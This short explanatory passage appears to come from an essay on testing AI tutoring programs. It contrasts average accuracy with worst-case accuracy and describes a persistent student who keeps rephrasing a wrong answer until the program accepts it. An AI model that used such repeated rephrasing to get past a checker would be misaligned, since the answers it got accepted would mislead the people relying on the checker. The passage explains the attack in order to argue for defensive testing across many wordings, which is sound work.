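Ordinary wordings are harder to guard against because they don't need to look suspicious. A student who wants a tutoring program to accept a wrong answer can keep rephrasing it until the program does. Even if the program fails on only a few wordings in a hundred, a persistent student has a good chance of finding one. That student sees something close to the program's worst-case performance, even though its average accuracy hasn't changed. A lace teacher who asks each question once doesn't search through wordings this way, so what matters to her is the average accuracy on lace questions. A developer can estimate that average from a few hundred lace questions with checked answers, but protecting the tutoring program requires testing many wordings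 of each question.
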